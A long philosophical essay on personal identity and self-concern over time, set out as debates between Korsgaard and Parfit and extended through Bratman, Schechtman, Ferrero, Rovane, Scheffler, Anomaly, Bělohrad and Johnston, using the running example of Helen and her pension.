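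Bratman suggests that the young man lacks something like what is missing when two people fail to act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do so partly through the other's intention, and each fits the details to what the other is doing. Similarly, on the day he decides to fly, Bratman intends to do it through the intention he will still have on Sunday, and on Sunday he fits the details to what he decided earlier. He is acting "together" with himself, which Bratman offers as a metaphor, since there is only one agent. He thinks the closest social parallel is the building of a cathedral over generations, where the later masons cannot influence the earlier ones.

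Korsgaard would say that a person who refused every commitment to later occasions could not act. Bratman says only that people commonly want to govern their own lives over time, that this is worth wanting, and that wanting it can sometimes help them resist temptation. He offers no argument against someone who does not want it. This looks like a weakness beside Korsgaard's argument, which she addresses to everyone who acts, but her argument also fails against such people if Garnett is right that Jeremy, the student who drifts from one desire to the next, never breaks his own principle.

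### Managing oneself like another person

*Diversity in unity* (Schechtman 2008) argues that Bratman's metaphor is partly true in a literal sense, because people do experience parts of their own lives as belonging to someone else. A hurtful remark from last week is still vivid, but a person may need a photograph to recall a childhood holiday. A mother in mid-career may find her student years as remote as another woman's life. Decisions also weaken over time, because a person who resolves today to get up early next Monday will have to decide again on Monday.

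Schechtman's main example is Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*. Since a violent attack, he has been unable to form lasting memories, and every seven minutes or so he finds himself in surroundings he does not recognise. He believes that the attacker raped and murdered his wife, and he is devoted to finding the man. To keep the search going, he leaves himself notes and labelled photographs and tattoos the most important facts on his skin. Schechtman points out that revenge cannot be the project of a Leonard who exists for only seven minutes, since he neither suffered the attack nor has time to catch the culprit. It makes sense only as the project of someone who persists for much longer. Leonard becomes such a person by thinking of himself as one and organising his life accordingly.

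Leonard's case is meant to show unity of agency in someone who has almost no unity as a subject of experience. But Parfit could reply that Leonard still has psychological connections over time. He keeps his character and his memories from before the attack, and a tattoo can carry an intention from one day to the next, which counts as a connection if such connections can have any cause. The case therefore separates agency from Relation R less cleanly than it separates agency from memory.

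Leonard's tattoo states what the man did, rather than ordering Leonard to kill him, because the Leonard who reads it will want a reason. Near the end of Memento, he learns that his quest is pointless, and he arranges his notes so that he will forget this and carry on. He is manipulating his later self as he would an opponent. Yet he does it only because he wants to go on having a life, and he can want that only if he thinks of the man he is deceiving as himself. He would not need to organise that man's life, though, if he felt no division between them.

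Schechtman thinks everyone takes both attitudes, as when a man leaves his car at home before a New Year's party or asks a friend to give him only one cigarette an hour. She draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argues that the appeal of a reward rises steeply as it comes close. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward's appeal equals its value divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A party on Friday is worth 50 to Helen, and doing well in an exam on Saturday is worth 80. On the Sunday before, the party's appeal is 50/6, or about 8, and the exam's is 80/7, or about 11, so she resolves to stay in. By Friday the party's appeal has risen to 50 and the exam's only to 40.

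Ainslie proposes that Helen choose for all such Fridays at once, as if her selves on different Fridays had made a bargain that each would keep if the others did. Bratman objects that both sides of a bargain must be able to respond, and the Helen who made the resolution will be gone when a later Helen breaks it. Helen still has her own reason to hold firm this Friday if she expects that giving in once will lead her to give in again.

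Schechtman therefore describes imprudence differently from Parfit. When Helen is tempted at twenty to skip her pension, both sides of the conflict belong to her at that age, because she sees herself as someone living now and also as someone with a whole life to provide for. The conflict is not between a woman of twenty who wants money and a woman of seventy who wants comfort. Schechtman does not think people should always take the longer view, because a life planned so rigidly that a person never indulges momentary wishes may be as flawed as a chaotic one.

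Schechtman keeps both the picture of a single agent and the picture of a succession of agents, the second of which Korsgaard withdrew. She also requires less for agency than Korsgaard does. For her, Leonard counts as unified because he can coordinate what he does over time, even though he deceives himself and his quest makes no sense. She is unsure whether Korsgaard would call him a defective agent or deny that he has unified himself at all.

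Some ways of managing oneself don't involve treating oneself as another agent. The dieter who keeps no snacks in the house may just be managing her appetite, as she manages the cold by wearing a coat. Leonard's deception is different because he plants false reasons for a later Leonard to act on. Schechtman's claim fits cases like Leonard's better than it fits most cases of dieting.

### The story of a life

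Schechtman is better known for her narrative view, which she first set out in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). In an interview with niin & näin, *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains that people keep track of their life stories in the background, without having to tell them to themselves, and that this affects how they experience what they are doing. For example, she answers the interviewer's questions as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career. People cannot make up any story they like, because it has to fit the basic facts about where they were born, what they have done and whom they know.

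Parfit treats a life as a set of separate connections, each of which counts in much the same way, whereas in a story an event gets its significance from the whole. Stopping for coffee on the way to work may turn out to matter enormously if someone meets her future husband there. A story can also include things that merely happen to a person, such as an illness or a bereavement, which are hard to fit into Korsgaard's account.

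Altshuler, in *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, argues that any unified story of a person's life leaves out parts of her that still influence her. If she includes everything, the story loses its unity, and she is again left with a collection of past events pushing her into the future. He concludes that stories are better at guiding what a person does than at settling whether she is the same person.

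Schechtman has since moved in a similar direction. She now distinguishes the "moral self", who can understand her own history and answer for her actions, from the "basic person", whose biological, psychological and social life begins before she can reason and may continue after she no longer can. If Helen develops dementia at eighty, she will gradually lose her moral self but remain the same basic person, and the people who care for her can draw on her history when deciding what to do for her. This view explains why the songs she still enjoys are hers, but it gives up the idea that agency is what fundamentally makes her one person.

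### Inviting one's later self

Parfit's successive selves drift apart because their memories, aims and traits change. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, argues that people can become estranged from their past selves merely because time passes. A person can act, and can form or give up beliefs and intentions, only in the present. Ferrero uses the term "temporal self" for the person during the short stretch that she experiences as now. Helen at twenty can make plans for herself at forty-five, but however little her character changes, the later Helen will have to decide for herself whether those plans, and the values behind them, are still hers.

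She might tell herself that she ought to accept them because she is the same person who made them. Ferrero thinks this is ambiguous. It could mean that she is continuous with the student who made them. That is true, but it gives her no reason to accept them, because people can change their values completely without any break in continuity. It could also mean that she and the student are parts of a single agent trying to live a coherent life. But that is true only if she accepts the student's standpoint, so she cannot cite it as her reason for accepting that standpoint.

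Ferrero therefore compares a long-term decision to an invitation. When Helen begins her law degree, she invites her later selves to continue it as the same agent. A later Helen accepts just by carrying on, usually without noticing that she had a choice, and then shares one practical standpoint with the earlier Helen. This goes further than cooperation, in which the parties agree on a goal but keep separate standpoints. Making one cooperating person suffer for another's benefit requires special justification, whereas someone who shares a standpoint with her later self can accept hardship now for her own advantage later.

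Like Korsgaard, Ferrero thinks people achieve this unity by how they act and think, but he does not think they must achieve it over a whole lifetime. He describes people who live in stable surroundings and never plan beyond the day. If someone suddenly asks one of them about retirement, Ferrero sees no reason she must immediately identify with the old woman who will need the money. She may deal with that woman as she would with someone else. He also takes seriously the philosopher Galen Strawson's view that people may be better off living as a series of selves, although he doubts that stronger kinds of unity usually do harm.

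A unified life may still have unclear boundaries. Helen at forty-five may share many aims with both the student she was and the woman of seventy she expects to become, although the student and the woman of seventy share almost none. Ferrero points out that such unity comes in degrees and is not transitive. Parfit said the same about psychological connectedness, so an opponent of his who relies on a shared standpoint also has to deal with links that weaken over time. Ferrero adds that some legal practices, such as holding an old man liable for debts he ran up in his youth, may depend only on continuity. The law could treat Helen's pension the same way, whatever she thinks of her old age.

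### Several agents in one body

Carol Rovane goes further and asks why an agent's boundaries should follow those of a human life at all. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2019), she describes herself as a reductionist about agents. On her view, an agent is nothing more than a set of thoughts, intentions and other attitudes that belong together because of a commitment to rational unity. Someone with this commitment tries to resolve conflicts among her beliefs, accept what her attitudes imply, and rank her options consistently, so that if she prefers law to medicine and medicine to teaching, she also prefers law to teaching. Above all, she tries to work out what it would be best to do given everything she believes and values.

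Babies do not have this commitment. According to Rovane, they start out acting on the desires of the moment without caring which desires those are, so being born human does not make anyone an agent. Unity takes effort, which people can make within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several. Suppose Helen and her partners in a law firm pool their knowledge and aims and decide everything at work by asking what would be best for the firm. If they are committed to making those decisions rationally consistent as a whole, the firm is an agent in the same sense as any individual. Helen's thoughts at work then belong to the firm's point of view, and the rest of her may form an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane claims only that such groups are possible, though she suspects that some already exist.

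Korsgaard also believes in group agents, but she treats the agent with a single human body as the basic kind, because everything that shares a body has to act through it. This does not obviously stop several agents from living in one body. They would need to agree on who controls it and when, but two families who share a holiday cottage also need a timetable, and each still has its own aims and budget. Korsgaard could answer that a timetable will not settle every dispute. If the firm needs Helen to work all night and her mother needs her to be awake in the morning, someone has to weigh the two claims, and whoever does so is deliberating for Helen as a whole. This answer has some force because Rovane herself requires this kind of deliberation of an agent. Sharing a body makes it hard for agents to remain separate for long, but not impossible, and it is no obstacle to agents with many bodies.

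In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) holds that this same commitment gives persons their distinctive ethical status, so the number of agents matters morally. Many people will find it hard to believe that a law firm could have that status. On her view, a smoker who resolves every Sunday to quit, buys cigarettes every Monday and reproaches himself for it is a single agent who has failed, because a person keeps a commitment she fails to live up to as long as she is ready to criticise herself for failing. To argue that a doctor could protect one agent from another, a paternalist would need a smoker who felt no regret on Mondays and thought of Sunday's resolution as somebody else's business.

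### Leading a life

Samuel Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) takes up the idea of leading a life, on which Korsgaard rested her reply to Parfit, but gives more room to feeling. Thomas Nagel, reviewing it in the London Review of Books, quotes Scheffler's remark that leading a life is "not only an agential undertaking but an emotional and affective one". Scheffler's main example is grief. It seems right for grief to fade, even though the reason for it remains, since the person is still dead. Scheffler explains that grief stops the mourner from getting on with her life, but her reasons to do so never went away, and in time they prevail.

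Scheffler also thinks that people face a problem of "temporal dissonance", since their lives extend over decades but they are confined to the present moment. This is close to Ferrero's problem. Nagel admits that he does not feel the problem, because the emotions Scheffler describes already connect the present to the past and future. A woman who feels remorse for something she did ten years ago is hardly confined to the present. This reply is less effective against Ferrero, who could say that she still has to decide now whether she stands by what she did then.

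The other theme of the book is attachment. People can recognise the value of far more things than they can care about, and Scheffler holds that a life gets its content from the particular friends, projects and activities a person commits herself to. He thinks that looking after one's own friends first is part of valuing a friendship, and so is not a bias. He adds that people want to meet demands they did not invent, such as the difficulty of learning the violin or the needs of a friend, as well as to satisfy their desires. A good friend also defers to the other's understanding of what she needs, even when he disagrees. Parfit compared a person's concern for her future to friendship. If the comparison holds, it might give her a reason to consider what her later self will want as well as what she now thinks will be good for her.

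Ed Jesudason, who works for the health service in Edinburgh, replied to Nagel's review in a letter to the same magazine. He pointed out that some people survive a cardiac arrest with such severe memory loss that they can no longer relate to their own past or future. Their present still contains good things, including the company of those who care for them.

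## Whether the practical standpoint can set the metaphysics aside

Plans, life stories and commitments may all help to unify a life. Parfit could accept this and still say that Relation R is what gives Helen a reason to care about being poor at seventy, and that very little connectedness will be left by then. To answer him, Korsgaard has to show that facts about Relation R do not settle how much Helen should care. Anomaly argues that she fails, because anyone who accepts Parfit's metaphysics, as Korsgaard does for the sake of argument, must also accept some of its practical consequences.

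### From "is" to "ought"

Hume complained that moralists move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the inference. Korsgaard makes the same complaint about Parfit, since Helen could be certain that a future person will be her and still have to decide whether that person's desires have a claim on her.

Anomaly replies that Parfit starts from a reason nearly everyone accepts, such as the reason to promote one's own good, and asks how far it extends if there is no further fact. Parfit never tries to derive a reason from a bare fact. The Extreme Claim is that without the further fact nothing justifies special concern for one's own future. The Moderate Claim, which Anomaly takes Parfit to favour, is that Relation R can justify it. The Moderate Claim permits Helen to care less about herself at seventy but does not require her to. On either claim, Anomaly says, Parfit moves from one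 "ought" to another, and metaphysics only changes the scope of reasons that people already had. He compares this to the case of someone who wants less pain in the world and believes, with Descartes, that animals are automatons. If she learns that animals suffer, her principle stays the same but now covers them.

The Extreme Claim fits this pattern well. Suppose a man has been saving to leave money to a cousin, then discovers that the cousin never existed. If he stopped saving, nobody would accuse him of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Helen would be in the same position if her only reason to save was that her soul would still be there at seventy. Korsgaard therefore has to deny that Helen's reason ever depended on anything like a persisting soul.

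The Moderate Claim fits less well. On Parfit's own account, Helen at seventy is the same person as Helen at twenty. If the accepted reason is to promote one's own good, it covers her at seventy just as fully once we accept his metaphysics. To justify less concern, Parfit needs a different principle, that concern should depend on how closely one is connected to the person who will benefit. No discovery about what persons are can establish that principle. Parfit knew this, so he relied on comparisons with friendship and complicity, which Korsgaard is free to reject. The problem remains even though the Moderate Claim only permits Helen to care less, because calling an attitude "not irrational" is already a judgement about reasons. So Anomaly clears Parfit of a crude mistake, but Korsgaard complained that the step "requires justification", and she can still say that Parfit has not justified it.

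### How far ahead people plan

Korsgaard argued that people need to be one agent over time because their relationships and projects take time. Anomaly asks how much time these take. A friendship may last some months and a rewarding project a few weeks. If Korsgaard's conclusion is only that people must be unified for that long, Parfit can accept it, since he never doubted that people are closely connected to who they will be next month. Her argument does not show that people must be unified over a whole lifetime, because they can have friendships and projects without such lasting unity.

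Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, presses the same objection. He thinks Korsgaard has shown that the members of a project team must be united, but not that the team includes everyone who will ever occupy the body. As evidence that people's plans rarely reach that far, he cites an experiment in which adults in their late twenties valued $1,000 due in a year at only $442 now, and fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds valued it at $343.

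These figures don't measure what Bělohrad needs. A twenty-eight-year-old will still have nearly all her memories, habits and aims in a year, and she probably has plans that extend well beyond that, yet she discounts money due then by more than half. If she applied the same rate every year, $1,000 due in ten years would be worth about 28 cents to her, and it would be hard to explain why anyone who discounted at that rate would train as a surgeon. People can evidently be impatient about money and still take their later selves into account.

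His other example, Galen Strawson, is more useful. Strawson describes himself as "episodic". He knows that he is one human being with a past and a future, but he has no significant sense that the self he is now aware of will be there later. He still reports a practical, gut-level concern for his future, at the low end of the normal range. If he is right about himself, people can decide and act without identifying with everyone who will later occupy their bodies. His report also suggests that concern for the future does not depend on that identification, though Bělohrad tends to assume that it does.

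Bělohrad also objects to the comparison between persons and states. Korsgaard said that people who share a territory urgently need to form a state, but the Czechs and Slovaks divided theirs in 1993, and Quebec has held two referendums on sovereignty. Bělohrad grants that a body, unlike a territory, cannot be divided into separately controlled parts, so the comparison may hold at a single time. However, different selves can control the same body at different times. The smoking boy can't claim only one lung, but he can use both until he is forty and leave them damaged for a later self.

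A Kantian has a better answer than either critic considers. Much of what people do in their twenties serves no definite project. Helen looks after her teeth, learns Spanish and stays on good terms with her sister partly because she expects to want things later that she cannot yet name. She is planning to remain someone who can make plans, and that plan has no natural end date, so it can extend to age seventy even though her ambition to practise law does not. But although this attitude is common, acting does not require it, since Helen could lack it and still decide to cross the road for a coffee.

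### Two verdicts on Picasso

Korsgaard regards the theoretical and practical standpoints as equally legitimate, which Anomaly thinks leads her into contradiction. Picasso at seventy-five is identical with Picasso at twenty-five from the practical standpoint but, Anomaly says, not from the theoretical one. If both standpoints yield truths, the older Picasso both is and is not the younger one. Korsgaard could say that each verdict is true only relative to its standpoint, but then nobody could say how things really are, and even biology and chemistry would depend on a standpoint.

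The Picasso example does not show this, because the young and old Picasso are also the same person on Parfit's theory. The old Picasso, and nobody else, was continuous with the young one. Parfit denies that their identity involves a further fact beyond this continuity, and Korsgaard explicitly says that she is not asserting one. She claims that Picasso had to regard himself as a single agent. Her claim is compatible with Parfit's denial, just as France may be the same state it was in 1800 even if historians doubt that the French are the same nation.

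However, this defence creates a problem for Korsgaard. If the two standpoints concern different relations, then her claims about agency do not correct Parfit's claims about Relation R. She and Parfit disagree about which relation should guide Helen's concern for her future, and the distinction between standpoints does not settle that question.

Anomaly also offers Korsgaard a way out that he doubts she would take. In an example he borrows from Robert Nozick, a mother hears strong evidence in court that her son has committed a terrible crime. It is rational for her to believe that he did it, but the belief might be so painful that the rational thing to do is to avoid it. Perhaps people who find Reductionism disturbing should likewise ignore it when they decide how to act. He is right that this would be a poor defence. The mother is avoiding an answer to her question, but Korsgaard thinks that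 metaphysics has not answered Helen's question.

### Whether having to believe something makes it true

Anomaly objects that even if nobody can deliberate without thinking of herself as one agent who chooses, it does not follow that she is one. If earlier causes fully determine what a person will decide, her feeling of freedom is irrelevant, however persistent it is. Sidgwick had said much the same about Kant's postulates. He did not think his inability to act rationally without assuming something was a sufficient reason to believe it.

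Korsgaard replies that calling agency an illusion assumes the primacy of the theoretical standpoint, which is the point at issue. The same reply would be bad in many other cases. A climber who can't go on unless she believes that her rope will hold cannot dismiss an engineer's doubts by accusing him of favouring theory, because engineers can find out whether the rope will hold. Korsgaard's reply is better only because she is defending a way of taking responsibility for one's decisions, not the existence of a chooser that scientists could discover. It isn't obvious what observation could show this way of taking responsibility to be mistaken.

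Anomaly argues that theory comes first, using the example of someone deciding whether to take the A train or the Q train to Brooklyn. She relies on beliefs about routes and maps that she did not arrive at by deliberating. If theoretical beliefs lost their authority, practical reasoning would have nothing to work with. Korsgaard can agree, since a passenger can learn from the map which trains go to Brooklyn but not whether she should go there.

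His harder example is a traveller to Australia who can go by plane or by Parfit's scanning booth. She used to think the booth would kill her, but now accepts that psychological continuity is enough for survival. Anomaly says that if the booth is cheap and reliable, it would be irrational, other things being equal, for her to choose the plane. Her change of metaphysical view has therefore changed what she should do, and reasoning from the practical standpoint alone could not have done that.

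But a Reductionist should hesitate to describe the case this way. If the traveller knows what the booth will do to her cells, memories and character, then on Parfit's view she already knows everything that will happen, and "Will it be me?" is a question about how to describe it. She still has to decide whether that kind of continuation is worth having. For someone who believes in souls, whether his soul will get to Australia is a further question of fact. So a Reductionist has less to learn from metaphysics about her survival than a believer in souls does.

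### Parfit's unfinished reply

Parfit seems never to have published a full answer to Korsgaard. In a footnote to *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), he quotes her description of deliberation and takes her to object that his view reduces acts to things that happen and so misses the essence of agency. He then says that he cannot even start to respond to this objection in that paper.

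The essay contains the beginnings of a response. Parfit imagines beings who think much as we do but have no concept of a person. They talk about bodies and sequences of thoughts, experiences and acts. Where we say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that the sequence called Tenzing included a climbing of Everest, and instead of "I am angry" they say "Anger has arisen here". One of them, on a mountain with a storm approaching, wonders, "Should this include a crossing of that ridge of ice?" and concludes that it should and that the ascent must begin at once. Unless the climber is weak-willed, it begins. Parfit admits that people find it hard to regard a decision as an event while they are making it. But they readily think of their own past decisions and other people's decisions as events, so he suggests the difficulty may be a "perspectival illusion".

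This suggestion is open to Korsgaard's complaint, since it treats the view from outside as the accurate one. The climber is a more interesting case. Parfit wanted to show that decisions could make sense without the thought of someone who makes them. Yet the climber asks what "this" should include, where "this" is a sequence stretching from the present thought to the far side of the ridge, and decides for the whole sequence. The climber has given up the word "I" but has kept a single point of view from which to decide about more than the present moment, which is most of what Korsgaard needs. But if the climber can do this without any concept of an agent, Korsgaard is wrong to say that people have to see their choices as having choosers.

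In the essay, Parfit withdrew his earlier claim that we could describe reality fully without saying that people exist. Quassim Cassam had pointed out that people have thoughts about themselves, and that nobody can report these thoughts completely without mentioning the people they are about. Parfit did not think this damaged Reductionism.

None of Parfit's other writings on identity seems to answer Korsgaard. He discussed Reductionism at length in *Comments* (1986), but that appeared three years before her paper. *Reading Parfit* (1997), a collection of essays on his work, has chapters by Simon Blackburn and Mark Johnston, who also doubt that his metaphysics has the consequences he drew from it, but none by Parfit. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, cites a 1995 essay as Parfit's response to Johnston and two others. He also mentions Korsgaard's and Blackburn's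 objections, but cites no response to them.

According to Suikkanen, Parfit was briefly an animalist in the 1990s, then returned to a more sophisticated version of his old view and was still defending it in 2012. *On What Matters* does not discuss personal identity. Suikkanen attributes this to Parfit's aim of showing how much Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists agree, since a controversial theory of persons would have put many of them off. In the 1999 essay Parfit mentioned a planned book, *The Metaphysics of the Self*, but he never published it.

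### Blackburn's formal unity

Blackburn usually sides with Hume, but here he supports the Kantian view. As Anomaly explains, he begins with what he calls the unity reaction. However we describe a case of division or drastic change from the outside, each resulting person will experience life as a single agent. Blackburn thinks that any practical reasoning brings with it a "purely formal unity of the self". A host who wonders whether to show his holiday slides or offer his guests a drink is deciding how the evening will go, not predicting it, and he necessarily thinks of the possibilities as open and of himself as one agent. Even if he believes that survival comes in degrees, he will feel compelled to say that a given future person either will or won't be him.

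Anomaly treats this as a claim about human psychology, which a single exception would refute. As an exception, he suggests a man who has just learned that he has Alzheimer's disease. The man may come to accept that the patient he is turning into will have only some degree of Relation R to him, and may then decide what to do without believing that he simply will, or simply won't, be that patient.

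The example is less decisive than Anomaly thinks. People who dread dementia usually dread something that will happen to them, such as no longer recognising their children. The man can accept that few of his memories will survive and still assume that he will be the one who has lost them. Parfit distinguishes cases where connectedness fades from cases where identity is in doubt. Still, Anomaly needs only one exception, and Parfit is a good candidate, since he said that becoming a Reductionist had made him care less about his own future.

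A purely formal unity would survive such exceptions, but only because it requires so little. Every committee meeting has one person in the chair, but that doesn't show whether the same person was in the chair last year. Likewise, the man with Alzheimer's is one deliberator today and will be one next month, but that doesn't settle how much he should give up for the patient he will become. Korsgaard would add that he unifies himself by choosing on principles he regards as his own. Blackburn cannot easily agree with her, because in a later book he dismissed as a fantasy the idea that a deliberator can stand apart from her desires and inherited attitudes.

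### Concern that needs no foundation

Johnston thinks that both sides are looking for something that people can do without. According to Bělohrad, Johnston's view, which he calls minimalism, holds that metaphysical pictures develop around practices such as caring for one's future but do not justify them. An ordinary further fact, such as the fact that Helen will exist at seventy, differs from any fact about her body, because a person and a body can cease to exist at different times, but it adds no new ingredient to the world. A superlative further fact would add one, such as a soul. Johnston agrees with Parfit that there are no superlative further facts, and denies that Helen's concern for her future ever relied on them. She cares about her friends because they are her friends and about her future because it will be hers. Each such concern is reasonable until someone gives a specific reason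 to doubt it, and nobody can doubt them all at once.

He tests this with a variation on the scanning booth. A space agency replicates its astronauts for a mission from which nobody will return. The machine leaves each original slightly confused and forgetful, so the replica has more of Relation R to the astronaut who walked in than the original does. An astronaut who thought that only Relation R mattered would want to go on the mission himself and leave the replica at home. Almost anyone would prefer to send the replica. Johnston adds that you would be a poor friend to the astronaut if you hoped to keep the replica because its memory was better.

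Parfit can say that these preferences show how hard it is to stop believing in the further fact. He also argued more generally, in *Is personal identity what matters?* (Parfit, 2007), that because identity just consists in physical and psychological continuities, any importance it seems to have must really belong to them. This inference is doubtful. A goal in football consists in a ball's crossing a line under certain conditions, but supporters care whether the ball crosses the line because that would be a goal, not the other way round.

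Johnston's view is weaker when a person's natural concern for her future self fades. He allows that she can fail to identify with that future self, but thinks this reasonable only if she has a considerable reason to inhibit her natural tendency to identify with it. At twenty, Helen cares about herself next month and perhaps next year, but beyond that her concern fades without her inhibiting it. If concern needs no justification because it is natural, her lack of concern for herself fifty years from now may need none either.

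Bělohrad raises a related objection. He accepts that people rightly care about their friends and their futures without consulting a theory, provided they are sure who their friends are and which future is theirs. But some friendships end because one friend has changed too much, and a wife may stay attached to a violent, alcoholic husband long after it is reasonable to. A patient in the early stages of dementia may wonder whether to sign an advance directive. Telling her to care about the later patient "because it will be you" begs the question, since informed people disagree about whether it will be. Bělohrad concludes that metaphysics keeps a limited but useful role in such cases.

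But the wife needs to see clearly what her husband is like now, and a theory of identity will not help her. The dementia patient needs to know how much of her mind will survive, and her doctors can tell her more than a metaphysician. Another of Bělohrad's examples supports him better. Some people refuse cremation because they believe God will resurrect their bodies. If burial does nothing to make them immortal, they lose this reason for refusing, however natural it felt.

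Johnston has not always kept metaphysics and ethics apart. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, discusses Johnston's later argument about "personites", which are like people but do not last as long. One might last only for Helen's twenties. If it had the same moral status as Helen, she could wrong it by saving for a pension that it would never draw. Johnston argues that personites would have that status if they existed, that this consequence is untenable, and that they therefore do not exist. Kowalczyk rejects the argument and thinks a plausible ethics could accommodate them. Whoever is right, a thoroughgoing minimalist should not have been worried by personites, because on the minimalist view Helen's concern for her whole life was reasonable whatever else existed.

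### Whether the argument goes in a circle

Korsgaard writes that in choosing careers and pursuing friendships people "both presuppose and construct" a continuing identity. It is hard to see how they can do both, because if Helen must already be one agent over time to plan a career, planning a career cannot be what makes her one. DeMatteo (2019), in *Practical Identity and Practical Principles*, calls Korsgaard's view incoherent because it makes the self something that people posit out of a practical need to unify their desires, even if they find no self through theoretical inquiry. This raises the question of who has that need.

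Parfit faced a similar charge from John McDowell, who doubted that anyone could understand what an experience is without already having the idea of someone who has it. If McDowell is right, Reductionists cannot explain persons in terms of experiences. Parfit relied partly on Sydney Shoemaker's notion of quasi-memory, which is like memory except that it leaves open who had the experience. He also appealed to his imagined beings, who understand experiences without the concept of a person and so could learn that concept afterwards.

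Korsgaard could try the same move with "quasi-intentions", which one agent forms and a later agent, the same or not, carries out. But this would bring back the case of the medieval masons, and she thinks a single life is not like that. She would do better to say that the human body comes first. It lasts from age twenty to seventy whatever anyone plans, and its functions become one agent by acting together. Similarly, people who found a club adopt its rules in the club's name, and beforehand they need only be in the same room. On this view, Helen presupposes a living body and constructs an agent, so there is no circularity.

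Korsgaard's argument becomes circular again when she tries to persuade someone with it, for the reason Ferrero gave about accepting the plans of one's earlier self. If Helen and the seventy-year-old woman are one agent only because Helen takes the woman's interests as her own, then being one agent gives Helen no reason to start taking them as her own.

Johnston's book *Surviving Death* (2010) suggests how a person's attitudes could help make her one person without any illusion. *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* explains that he compares identity to colour. People's responses to a surface help determine whether it is red, and a person's responses to certain interests help determine whether they are hers and whether she persists. This would answer Anomaly's objection that thinking of oneself as one person does not make it so, because thinking of oneself that way would partly make it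 so. Johnston concludes that extremely good people, who care about everyone's interests as much as their own, survive death in the people who come after them. But if Helen does not respond to the interests of the woman of seventy as her own, then on this view they may not be hers, which would strongly support a paternalist who wanted to protect that woman from Helen.

### What would decide it

More metaphysics is unlikely to settle the dispute, because Korsgaard accepts Parfit's metaphysics and still disagrees with him. Surveys would not settle it either. If they showed that few people identify with themselves in old age, Parfit could say that this is not irrational, and Korsgaard could say that these people are not yet fully unified. The dispute is about what makes special concern for one's own future reasonable, so the most useful cases are those in which connectedness, agency and identity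 do not all occur together.

Suppose a drug will leave Helen in pain for the last week of her life, too confused to make any decision and unable to move. The pain will not interrupt any of her plans, since she has none for that week and will die at the end of it. She still seems to have a strong reason of her own to prevent the pain. If so, agency cannot be the only ground for self-concern. Korsgaard can say that the pain belongs to the animal that Helen also is, but then Helen's reason to care about that animal does not come from leading a life.

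In another case, Helen founds a legal charity at thirty and still runs it at seventy by the rules she wrote, although she has kept hardly any of her early memories and opinions. In an alternative future, a seventy-year-old stranger runs it by the same rules and with the same devotion. If Helen at thirty may reasonably care more about her own poverty at seventy than about the stranger's, a shared project is not enough to explain why, and the few surviving memories do not seem enough either. The remaining explanation is the ordinary fact that one of these women will be Helen. Parfit would say that this fact consists in a body and some faint psychological links, and would ask why she should care so much about those. To defeat him, Korsgaard or Johnston would have to answer that question, or show that Helen may reasonably put her own old age first without an answer.

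## Whether a change counts as one's own

Someone can agree with Parfit that Relation R gives Helen a reason to care about her old age and still disagree with him about which of its links matter most. On his definition, Helen's lifelong quick temper and the career she chose and worked for both count as psychological connections. Korsgaard gives much more weight to the career. She calls such links authorial because they depend on the person's own choices, or on beliefs and desires the person has considered and accepted.

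If this is right, how much a person changes is a poor guide to whether she is still herself. "You are not a different person just because you are very different," Korsgaard writes. A person can change enormously and remain the same person if she brings the change about, while a smaller change that someone else imposes may make her a different person.

### The surgeon and the coward

Philosophers who write about personal identity often imagine mad surgeons who alter a patient's memories or character, and they usually stress how different the patient is afterwards. Korsgaard suspects that much of the sense of loss comes instead from someone else having made the change, and that the stories might affect us differently if the patient had asked for it. Her example is a coward who wants to be braver. He could train himself by facing small dangers until larger ones stopped frightening him, or he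 could take a drug or have an operation. She sees nothing wrong with the drug or the operation, provided that he wants courage for good reasons and that the result is real courage.

Suppose Helen at thirty is so afraid of speaking in court that she settles every case. In one version, she reads about a treatment, thinks about what kind of lawyer she wants to be, and books an appointment. In another, a surgeon removing her appendix disapproves of timid lawyers and gives her the same treatment while she is unconscious. She is equally brave afterwards in both versions, but she has changed herself only in the first.

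Parfit thinks that any cause of Relation R is as good as any other, which seems to leave no room for this distinction. Korsgaard can agree that it doesn't matter whether courage comes from practice or from a pill, but she replies that it matters who decides to use the means. Parfit can partly agree with her, because he already counts carrying out an earlier intention as a connection. Helen has this connection when she books the treatment and goes through with it, but the surgeon's version lacks it. If we simply count connections, though, one among hundreds makes almost no difference, so the disagreement is about how much weight an authorial connection should have.

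Parfit noticed that people react differently to deliberate changes and to what he called "abnormal interference". Korsgaard complains that he thought the abnormality worried them, not the interference. She seems right. A pill that cured cowardice would be very abnormal, but few of us would think that a man who chose to take one had become a different person.

Korsgaard also makes a stronger claim, that when wholly external forces change a person, the continuity needed for identity does not survive. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. After the surgeon's interference, Helen has the same body, clients and mother as before, and she has to decide what to do next. By Korsgaard's own argument about bodies and lives, she is the same agent. She can also complain that the surgeon changed *her*, which would make no sense if the old Helen had ceased to exist. The claim is better read as being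 about which of Helen's traits are her own, so that she is still Helen but her courage is the surgeon's doing rather than hers.

Even this weaker claim affects the argument about paternalism. Susan Wolf had suggested that people who saw themselves as merely R-related to their future selves would avoid projects that might change them greatly, because such a change would seem like death. Korsgaard answers that whether it seems like death depends on how the change comes about. A student who expects a legal career to make her tougher and more argumentative is not planning to be partly replaced. If Helen at seventy differs from the student mainly because of what she decided in between, the two are more closely related than one would judge by counting the surviving links, and Wilkinson has less reason to treat one as a danger to the other.

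### Changes that nobody planned

Few real changes are entirely the work of a surgeon or of the person who undergoes them. Korsgaard allows for changes that result from a person's own actions or from reactions for which she is responsible. The smoking boy becomes an addict through his own actions, although he never meant to. If causing a change is enough to make it one's own, his craving at forty is as much his own as a pianist's technique is hers. If the person must have aimed at the change, the condition excludes too much, because nobody who has a child or moves abroad can aim at being exactly the person they become. A sensible version would require the change to come about through the person's judgement. Jenny may come to care about different things as she gets to know her baby and sees what it needs. The boy's addiction does not meet this condition, because nicotine affects him whatever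 he thinks of it.

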